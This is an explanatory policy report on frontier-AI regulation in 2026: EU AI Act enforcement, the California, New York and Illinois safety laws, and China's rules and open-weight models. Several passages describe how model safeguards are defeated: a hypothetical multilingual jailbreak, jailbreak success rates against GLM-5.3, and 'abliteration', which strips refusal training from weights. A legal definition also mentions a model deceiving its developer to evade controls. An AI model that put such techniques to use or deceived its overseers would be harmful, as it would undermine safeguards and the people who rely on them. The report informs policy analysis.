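Signing the code is voluntary, but the legal duties it covers are mandatory. A signatory can use the code to demonstrate that it complies with Article 55 until the EU publishes a harmonised technical standard. Meeting that standard will give a company a legal presumption of compliance, which following the code does not. A company that signs the code and then ignores its commitments can still be fined.

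*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Meta must therefore show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". It could have trouble doing so with its existing safety framework, where the test is whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, because the code also covers models that make an attack significantly easier even if other tools can help. The Commission could reasonably ask Meta why its narrower test is good enough. Signatories avoid most of that argument, which is probably their main reason for signing.

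### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

The AI Office is part of the Commission, which takes the formal decisions. Its powers, from mildest to most severe, are:

| Power | What the Commission can do | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | Demand documents and answers by a deadline | 91 |
| Evaluation | Test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so | 92 |
| Required measures | Tell a developer to meet its general duties or reduce a serious systemic risk | 93 |
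| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Limit sales of a model or have the developer remove it from the market | 93 |
| Fine | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 101 |

An information request must state its legal basis and purpose. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation if the answers are insufficient.

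The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission, during an evaluation, request access to a model's source code, its weights and the infrastructure that runs it, up to the level that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company cannot see how officials are testing the model. When it appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. CAISI, by contrast, has tested models under voluntary agreements.

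The European Commission's power to require measures has an odd gap. *Article 93* lets it request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the general duties, but that clause does not mention Article 55. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern". If documents alone showed that a company was protecting its model's weights poorly, the Commission might have to evaluate the model before it could require a fix, although it could still pursue a fine. If a developer offers commitments during talks, the Commission can make them legally binding.

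According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 101 Fines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a developer can be fined for failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93, breaking the Act's rules or giving misleading answers. In each case, the breach must be intentional or negligent. The maximum fine is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

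A developer has at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings before the Commission can fine it. In an emergency, the implementing regulation allows the Commission to keep a model off the market temporarily before opening proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach. This power is the closest European equivalent to the US order against Fable 5, but it requires a suspected violation of published rules. A developer might challenge it in court, because the Commission created the power in a regulation that is meant to set out procedure.

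### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August. Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and the safety and security of models. According to Mondaq, however, the figure of more than 30 refers to companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The number of companies that received safety questions is not public.

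The safety requests covered security, independent evaluations and how developers monitor their models after release. Developers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about their Article 55 duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients.

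Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported on 11 October that the Commission was still reviewing the replies. A request does not mean the Commission has found that a company broke the law. By early December, the Commission had announced no formal evaluation, required measure, recall or fine under these rules.

This slow start was partly deliberate. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its first choice and formal powers as a fallback. Virkkunen has argued that the EU already has the tools to deal with AI systems that escape control. The Commission is building up its ability to apply the existing law to models with strong hacking skills. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is setting up its own secure test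 environments and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them.

### One model through the whole process

Suppose an American company has signed the code and plans to build the 400-billion-parameter model described earlier for sale in Europe. Its engineers calculate that training will take 3.6 × 10^25 operations, so the company has two weeks to notify the Commission. It could claim an exception, but a general-purpose model that is good at programming would be unlikely to qualify.

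During training, the company protects the weights and tests the model. Late in training, the model finds a previously unknown flaw in a web browser and writes a working exploit. Under the company's framework, this puts the model at a level that requires stronger safeguards. The company adds filters, restricts the most advanced functions to vetted users and has outside evaluators try to bypass these safeguards. It then decides that the remaining risk is acceptable, sends its report to the AI Office and releases the model. No official has approved the release, but the company may later have to defend the written reasons it gave the AI Office.

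Three months later, criminals jailbreak the model and use it in an attack that cripples a regional power company. The developer learns of its model's role on a Monday and has until Wednesday to make a first report. The AI Office requests information and learns from the answers that the company tested its filters almost entirely in English. The Commission then orders an evaluation, and its experts reproduce the jailbreak in Polish within a day.

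At this point the company would probably offer to improve its filters, and the Commission could make that promise binding. If the company refused to improve them, the Commission could request the improvements, restrict sales of the model in the EU and impose a fine. If the attacks were continuing, the Commission could suspend sales while it investigated.

If the company had published the weights, its duties before the release would have been almost the same. The Commission could still tell the company to stop distributing the model, but the criminals would keep their copy.

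### Whether the AI Office can check what developers tell it

The Commission needs staff who can use its powers. In *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, Stan (2026) reports that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff when enforcement began. They have to supervise companies on several continents that release new models every few months. AISI and SpecterOps spent five months building a single cyber range, so 36 people could not develop tests of that quality for every risk in the code.

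The AI Office can get help from its 60-member scientific panel and its lead scientific adviser, Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate. It can also hire evaluators. These experts would be most useful if the office concentrated on a few developers, as Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, recommends. Touzet told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years".

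The office also depends heavily on what developers choose to tell it. They run most of the tests, write the reports and decide whether an event counts as a serious incident. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company blog post. The duty to report serious incidents already applied in July, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaking it. It is unclear from Benifei's account whether OpenAI broke the law, because that depends on whether the intrusion met the legal definition of a serious incident and when OpenAI informed the AI Office.

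The Commission has since opened a whistleblower tool and a complaints channel for the public. *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (European Commission, 2026) describes a separate channel for companies that build products on another developer's model. Whistleblowers could be especially valuable for reporting security failures, since an outside customer cannot know how many employees are able to copy the model's weights.

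It is less clear whether the rules cover models that a company uses only internally. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Yet Article 55 covers risks from "development", the notification duty can begin before training ends, and Virkkunen says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. The most natural reading is that a developer preparing a model for sale in Europe must manage its risks during development. A model that never goes on sale is much more likely to fall outside the rules.

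The tests in the Hugging Face case involved both a commercial product, GPT-5.6 Sol, and an unreleased model. OpenAI could argue that the exclusion protected its work on the unreleased model. The Commission could answer that an attack on another company's live systems goes beyond laboratory testing. The EU courts have not decided the question, which matters because companies often use their strongest models internally before releasing them.

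Enforcement also carries political risk. In July the Commission announced that it would fine Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, and President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. Recalling a leading American model would probably provoke a much stronger reaction. The Google case suggests the Commission is willing to risk a political backlash over money and market power, but it has not yet had to do so over AI safety.

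### Europe's access to Claude Mythos

European officials spent the summer of 2026 trying to get access to Claude Mythos for defence. Anthropic offered it to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in late May, and the Commission confirmed on 1 June that talks were under way, according to CNA's *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic over possible future access*. Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos* reports that it was still undecided how much access Anthropic would get to European systems while ENISA used the model. The US export order then cut off foreign users.

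ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, three months after selected partners received it, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). It had not received the newest version, Mythos 5.1. Neither had AISI, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra, which had been on general release for about a week.

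Article 92 of the AI Act allows the Commission to evaluate a model to check a developer's compliance or investigate a systemic risk, but the Act did not give ENISA a right to use the model to find flaws in hospitals and power grids. For that, the EU needed Anthropic's agreement and, for part of the summer, the US government's permission.

The published accounts of the Mythos talks attribute the delay to the terms of access and the American restrictions. They do not support the possible criticism that the Act's rules make such delays worse.

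The objection is stronger for future models, because the Act defines "making available" broadly enough to include giving a model to a business for free. A developer that gave a restricted model to one Dutch power company might therefore take on all the systemic-risk duties, which is a reason to supply American partners first. For companies that have signed the code, the extra delay for Europe should be short, because they must do most of the same work before selling the model there anyway. A smaller developer with a good security tool and no European lawyers might never offer it in Europe.

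## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Congress has passed nothing comparable to the EU AI Act, so the American laws written for frontier models come from the states. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, take effect on 1 January 2027. All three require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but each developer decides what to commit to in its framework. None of the three lets state officials block a model's release because it is dangerous.

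The laws' modest scope is deliberate. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, SB 1047, and asked a group of experts for a new approach. A California State Assembly analysis calls the resulting SB 53 "very light-touch". In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she thought the original bill lacked "adequate specificity", and that the amendments aligned it with California's law. Illinois lawmakers reused much of the same text and added audits. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 52 to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House.

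### Which developers and which disasters

All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. This is ten times the EU's threshold, so the state laws would not cover the 400-billion-parameter model in the European example. Only a handful of models exceed the threshold today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The law firm also says the laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, wherever the developer is based.

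Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller developers of frontier models must still publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the main penalty clause in each law applies only to large developers, so the attorney general could not use it to fine a start-up with $400 million in revenue that hid a serious incident.

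The laws define "catastrophic risk" in nearly identical words, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

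The words "without meaningful human oversight" leave a large gap. If a criminal gang directed a model at each step of breaking into a power company, the attack would probably fall outside the definition, however much damage it did. Whether the definition applied would be less clear if the gang set only the goal. The EU's code of practice has no such limit, since it covers models that make large cyberattacks significantly easier for people.

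The definition excludes information only if it is publicly accessible in a similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore cannot excuse dangerous help by showing that a rival chatbot gives the same answer. Unlike Amazon's and Meta's thresholds, the definition does not become looser as rival models improve.

### What developers must publish

A large developer's framework must describe how the company sets and assesses the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and what protections it applies as a result. It must also describe the company's cybersecurity practices for keeping "internal or external parties" from altering or taking unreleased model weights. Neither requirement sets a minimum standard. A developer could set one very high threshold, or state that its security would not stop a skilled insider, and still have covered the required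 subject.

New York requires slightly more than the other two states, because its developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California and Illinois require them to describe only how they "approach" it. New York's new AI office can also write rules and consider further disclosure requirements, so it can address vague frameworks without a new law. In all three states, developers can black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

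Under SB 53, a large developer that deploys a new frontier model must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. "Deploy" includes giving a model to a single outside company, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The timing of a risk report for a model like Claude Mythos Preview therefore does not depend on the meaning of "publicly", although it did under Anthropic's own policy. Anthropic could still argue that the partners who used the model before 7 April were mainly evaluating it.

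Large developers must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. Officials could learn from these summaries about models that a company uses but never sells, which the EU's rules may not cover.

The laws differ most in the following respects:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
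| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it happened | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it happened |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
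| Whistleblower protection | Staff who handle the risk of critical incidents | None in the act | Staff who handle the risk of critical incidents |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
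| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

New York and Illinois also forbid large developers to operate a frontier model in the state unless they file a statement of their ownership and contacts and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The requirement resembles a licence, but the statement contains nothing about a model's safety.

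### Incidents and whistleblowers

The short deadlines apply to few events. A "critical safety incident" includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and a loss of control that kills or injures someone. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury. The EU's code gives signatories five days to report a serious security breach, including stolen weights, even if no one is hurt.

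The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Only this category can require a warning before any harm occurs. The intrusion at Hugging Face killed nobody and, on the published facts, would probably have been reportable only if OpenAI's agents had deceived OpenAI in this way.

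Whistleblowers could fill some of the gaps, but SB 53's special protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. A programmer outside the safety team who notices unguarded model weights may not be covered. SB 53 preserves California's general protection for employees who report legal violations, so the programmer is better protected when reporting that the company has broken its framework than when reporting something dangerous but lawful.

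For employees who do qualify, California's protection is fairly strong. They can sue over retaliation and recover legal fees. If an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. California's SB 53 also requires an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates to the employee, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the same requirement in Illinois's law as an advance on California.

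### A mandatory duty to keep voluntary promises

The duties to publish a framework and report incidents are mandatory controls, because a large developer that ignores them can be taken to court and fined. The safeguards in the framework are closer to voluntary commitments that become enforceable once a company publishes them. Each law allows a penalty when a large developer "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", so lacking a safeguard can be illegal for a company whose framework promised it but lawful for one whose framework did not.

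California's law still makes a company's promises easier to enforce. The state's attorney general has to show only that the company did not do what its framework promised, while the Federal Trade Commission would generally have to show that a broken promise was deceptive.

The drawback is that companies have a reason to promise less. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and the laws don't require the justification to be a good one. Anthropic's separate compliance document for California shows how a company can keep its more ambitious promises out of the law's reach.

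*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, makes the related argument that lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting leaves the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better rules by letting companies design their safeguards while the state checks their claims. This is a good reason to begin with disclosure, but SB 53's provisions for checking are weak because the law gives no agency an explicit right to inspect a developer's systems or test its models.

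Another bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), was introduced in February and would have shielded developers from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Its sponsor, Senator Bill Cunningham, later became a chief co-sponsor of SB 315, which contains no such shield. Under all three enacted laws, a developer that follows its framework still has to meet its obligations under other laws.

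### A stolen model

Suppose a developer with $5 billion in revenue promises in its framework that two people will approve every copy made of its model weights. In September 2028, its engineers switch off this check on one group of servers because they are hurrying to finish a launch. A month later, a thief uses one employee's password to copy the weights of an unreleased model.

The developer has broken its own framework, and each of the three attorneys general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation. The combined $3 million would be 0.06% of the developer's revenue. Telling the public in the meantime that it was following its framework could be a further violation, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The laws do not specify whether a check that was off for 30 days counts as one violation or 30, which could greatly change the total.

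However, the attorneys general might never find out about the theft. Nobody has died or been injured, so it is not a critical safety incident and the company does not have to report it under these laws. They would most likely hear about it from a member of the security team, who would have special protection in California and Illinois but not under New York's act.

In December, hackers use the stolen model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. In New York and Illinois, the developer must report the incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that its model was involved. In California, it must report within 15 days of discovering the incident. By this point the thief has had the weights for two months, and other hospitals have had no warning.

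A competitor that had never promised a two-person check could lose its model weights in the same way without violating its own framework. The competitor might face lawsuits under other laws, but the state AI laws would have penalised the company that promised the check, even though its security policy was better.

### What the Illinois audits add

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies the annual audit as the main difference between Illinois's law and California's and New York's. Large developers must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large developers, whichever is later. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work as intended.

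The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with its framework and disclosure duties, explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. In the stolen-model example, an auditor who compared the server settings with the framework could have found the missing check. But an audit in March would not have caught a check that engineers switched off in September. The auditor also does not have to decide whether the framework is strict enough, so a company that follows a weak one can pass. The external audits under the White House accord have the same limitation.

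Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings. However, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and can keep the same one indefinitely. The law does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm that earns large fees from testing a developer's models could also audit that developer.

Auditors can see all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. For security, the developer can make them work on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditors' report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

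There are probably too few qualified auditors. Established accounting and security firms can check whether a company kept a log or trained its staff, but few people can judge whether a test for biological weapons capability was any good. Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". The careers of the report's contributors show how small this field is. By the time it was published, one contributor had moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, another had joined Anthropic, and an adviser had joined OpenAI.

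Illinois partly avoids the problem by letting an audit firm meet the requirement if it has experience hiring or contracting with technical experts. Demand for audits should also be manageable in 2028 because there are few large developers. But if the number of frontier models passes 200 by 2030, many more companies may need audits, and auditors will compete with those companies for staff.

California could eventually follow Illinois in requiring outside audits. SB 1047 would have required them, but SB 53 does not. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, predicted that an audit requirement could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

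### The first year of enforcement

The public cannot tell how many incidents developers have reported since SB 53 took effect. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to start publishing anonymised annual summaries until January 2027. The attorney general must begin similar reports on whistleblower complaints then. A low number of reported incidents could mean that models caused little harm, that the law defines incidents too narrowly or that companies failed to report them.

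As of early December 2026, California does not appear to have announced a fine or lawsuit under SB 53. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, has been building an AI oversight programme, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*. His best-known AI investigation concerns sexualised images made by xAI's chatbot Grok rather than catastrophic risk.

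The Hugging Face intrusion could show how well SB 53 works, even if OpenAI did not have to report it as a critical incident. The attorney general could compare the company's published promises about internal security with how it ran the test. A case would depend on how specific those promises were.

### The federal effort to override state laws

President Trump has tried for a year to stop states from regulating AI, but the three laws still stand. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws are "onerous".

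An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The Justice Department set up the task force in January, but by May several other steps had stalled, including the Commerce Department's review of which laws were onerous, as National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reports. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides some state AI laws, such as Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no power to do this. But federal pressure can work without a court victory. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

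Congress has a much stronger power to override state law. In March the White House urged it to act, arguing that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft bill that would have frozen state laws on how companies build AI for three years while introducing considerably tougher federal regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the bill would have required licensed auditors to check large developers every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

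The two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the core of the three state laws. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would preserve state laws more protective of the public than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full text was still unavailable.

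Such a federal minimum would be simple to apply to a single deadline, since 72 hours is stricter than 15 days. It would be harder to apply if the federal law required more frequent audits but a state law defined incidents more broadly. The bill would need to specify who decides which law is stricter, and whether to compare whole laws or individual duties.

Industry groups want one national standard because different rules are expensive to follow, particularly for small companies. That argument is weak for these three laws, because they exempt small companies from most duties and share nearly all their definitions. A developer could write one framework for all three states and use the 72-hour deadline everywhere. Each state also lets developers meet some or all of their duties by following a federal regime it has approved as equivalent, although Illinois will accept only one that includes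 independent audits. The industry's concern would be more serious if many other states passed laws with different definitions.

At a debate on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, accepted that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. But he objected to a three-year freeze on state laws. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). In Utah's next session, Fiefia plans to reintroduce his own bill on safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblowers.

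Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). This makes a broad ban on state laws less likely. But Democrats lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, so Trump could block a federal law that left the stricter state rules in place. Unless Congress or a court intervenes before 1 January, the New York and Illinois laws will take effect on schedule.

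## China's filing rules and its open-weight models

In China, unlike in California or New York, a company must satisfy a regulator before it releases most kinds of chatbot to the public. The regulator mainly checks political and social content, and its binding rules contain little about hacking or weapons. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models. Some of these models are now good enough at hacking to limit what any other country can achieve by restricting its own developers.

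### Filing before launch

China's main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, enforces them. According to a Tech Jacks Solutions guide, a provider needs a security assessment if its service has "public opinion properties or capacity for social mobilization", which covers most public chatbots. But the measures apply only to services offered to the public within China, so they do not cover a model that a company uses internally or one that foreigners download.

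The provider tests its own service and submits a report when it files, according to *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the first technical standard for the process (reproduced by ETO AGORA). Every few months the CAC publishes a list of the services that have completed filing.

The current criteria are in the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. They include a manual check of 4,000 sampled items of training data. The standard is officially "recommended", but Tech Jacks Solutions points out that it becomes compulsory in practice when the CAC uses it to judge a filing.

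The most direct penalty is closure. According to Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), the CAC can take down a public AI service that has not completed filing, and is more likely to do so if the service has many users or produces illegal content. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, raised the fines for security failures and extended the law's reach outside China, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). The law firm Linklaters (2025) notes that the CAC often summons a company for an interview before imposing a formal penalty, which gives the company a chance to fix the problem.

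The best-known enforcement case involves Alien Chat, an AI companion service. Chambers reports that prosecutors have brought criminal charges against its founder over sexual content that the service's model generated.

### How far the rules cover weapons

The standard's list of risks begins with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. It then covers discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine. A chatbot could pass tests for all of these risks and still be highly capable of hacking.

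The first version of the standard told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, including the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test for any of these uses. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and revised in 2025, discusses the same dangers at greater length. The framework is guidance, so companies face no penalty for ignoring it.

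No binding law has taken its place. The new Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law supports AI research and calls for better risk monitoring, but it sets no limit on a model's capabilities. China Briefing reports that the government dropped a comprehensive AI law from its 2025 legislative agenda. The standards committee has since drafted a method for sorting AI applications by risk, and regulators could later attach binding duties to it.

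China came closer to regulating weaponisable capabilities on 16 October 2026, when its commerce and science ministries proposed new export controls. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes a proposed ban on exporting AI technology that generates malicious code, evades detection and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. A separate entry would ban exports of methods for genetically enhancing pathogens. Companies would need a licence to export AI tools that find software flaws, or the weights of the most advanced models. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that the commerce ministry's stated reasons include the danger that "non-state actors or malicious entities" could obtain such technology.

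A model would count as advanced if it used at least 10^26 operations in training, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked in the global top ten on some measure such as performance or usage. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that no released Chinese model had reached the training threshold by 20 October and only four had reached the parameter threshold. GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that has most worried Western security researchers, has 320 billion parameters, so the draft would cover it only through the vague top-ten test or one of the entries on hacking tools.

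The proposal also contains generous exceptions for open models. It exempts AI technology that is already public. ChinaTalk observes that this gives developers a reason to publish new models before the rules become final. The ministry promises automatic approval for later open-source releases that need a licence. In *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, Colville expects most releases to continue as before, but notes that the ministry could use the licensing step to delay or block one.

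Companies must already register exports of the listed technologies, but officials have not made clear whether publishing weights online counts as an export. The draft also does not cover the Chinese market, so a company that could not export an attack tool could still offer it in China under these rules.

Even so, developers appear to have responded to the proposal. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent removed some hacking functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship Qwen model. The timing suggests that the proposal influenced them, but they may also have had their own reasons. Z.ai had delayed the release of its GLM-5.3 model's weights for two weeks of safety work in August, two months before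 the ministries acted.

### What Chinese open-weight models can do

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models in mid-2026 trailed closed ones by four to seven months in hacking skill, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The leading open models AISI tested, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were both Chinese.

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out on 16 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests. In one, the model had to work through a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. In the other, ExploitBench, it had to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The testers compared Kimi K3 with American models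 whose safeguards they had switched off.

Anthropic used ExploitBench again after Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) gives the results. The last row below counts attempts rather than tasks, so it can't be compared with the row above it.

| Test | Chinese model | US models |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress through the 32-step network attack | GLM-5.2: step 11 | Most capable: step 28.5 |
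| Average progress through the same attack | Kimi K3: step 17 | Most capable: step 28.5 |
| Browser flaws for which the model ran its own code on the target, out of 41 | Kimi K3: 0 | Most capable: 20 on average |
| Successful browser exploits in 410 attempts | GLM-5.3: 50 | Claude Mythos Preview: 56 |

Kimi K3 was clearly behind, but it completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The network had no live defenders and contained a deliberate weak path, so the result shows a danger to small, poorly protected organisations rather than to a well-run bank.

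GLM-5.3 was much closer to the leaders. Less than five months after Anthropic announced that it would withhold Mythos Preview, anyone could download a model that did nearly as well on this benchmark. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) also reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, depending on the test. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

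Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and benefits if customers distrust open ones. But other testers reached broadly similar conclusions. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the security firm Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen multi-stage attack scenarios. The model completed three of them at least once and refused none of the tasks. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems.

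### Why a release is permanent

A hosted model has two kinds of protection. Filters, account checks and monitoring run on the developer's servers, and the developer can improve them or ban a user at any time. Refusal training is part of the model itself. Someone who downloads the weights runs the model without the server-side protections and can undo the refusal training.

One way to undo refusal training is "abliteration". Researchers compare the model's internal activity when it refuses a request with its activity when it answers one, find the pattern associated with refusing, and alter the weights to suppress it, leaving the rest of the model largely intact. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers weakened GLM-5.3's refusals this way, and that the model still performed most normal tasks.

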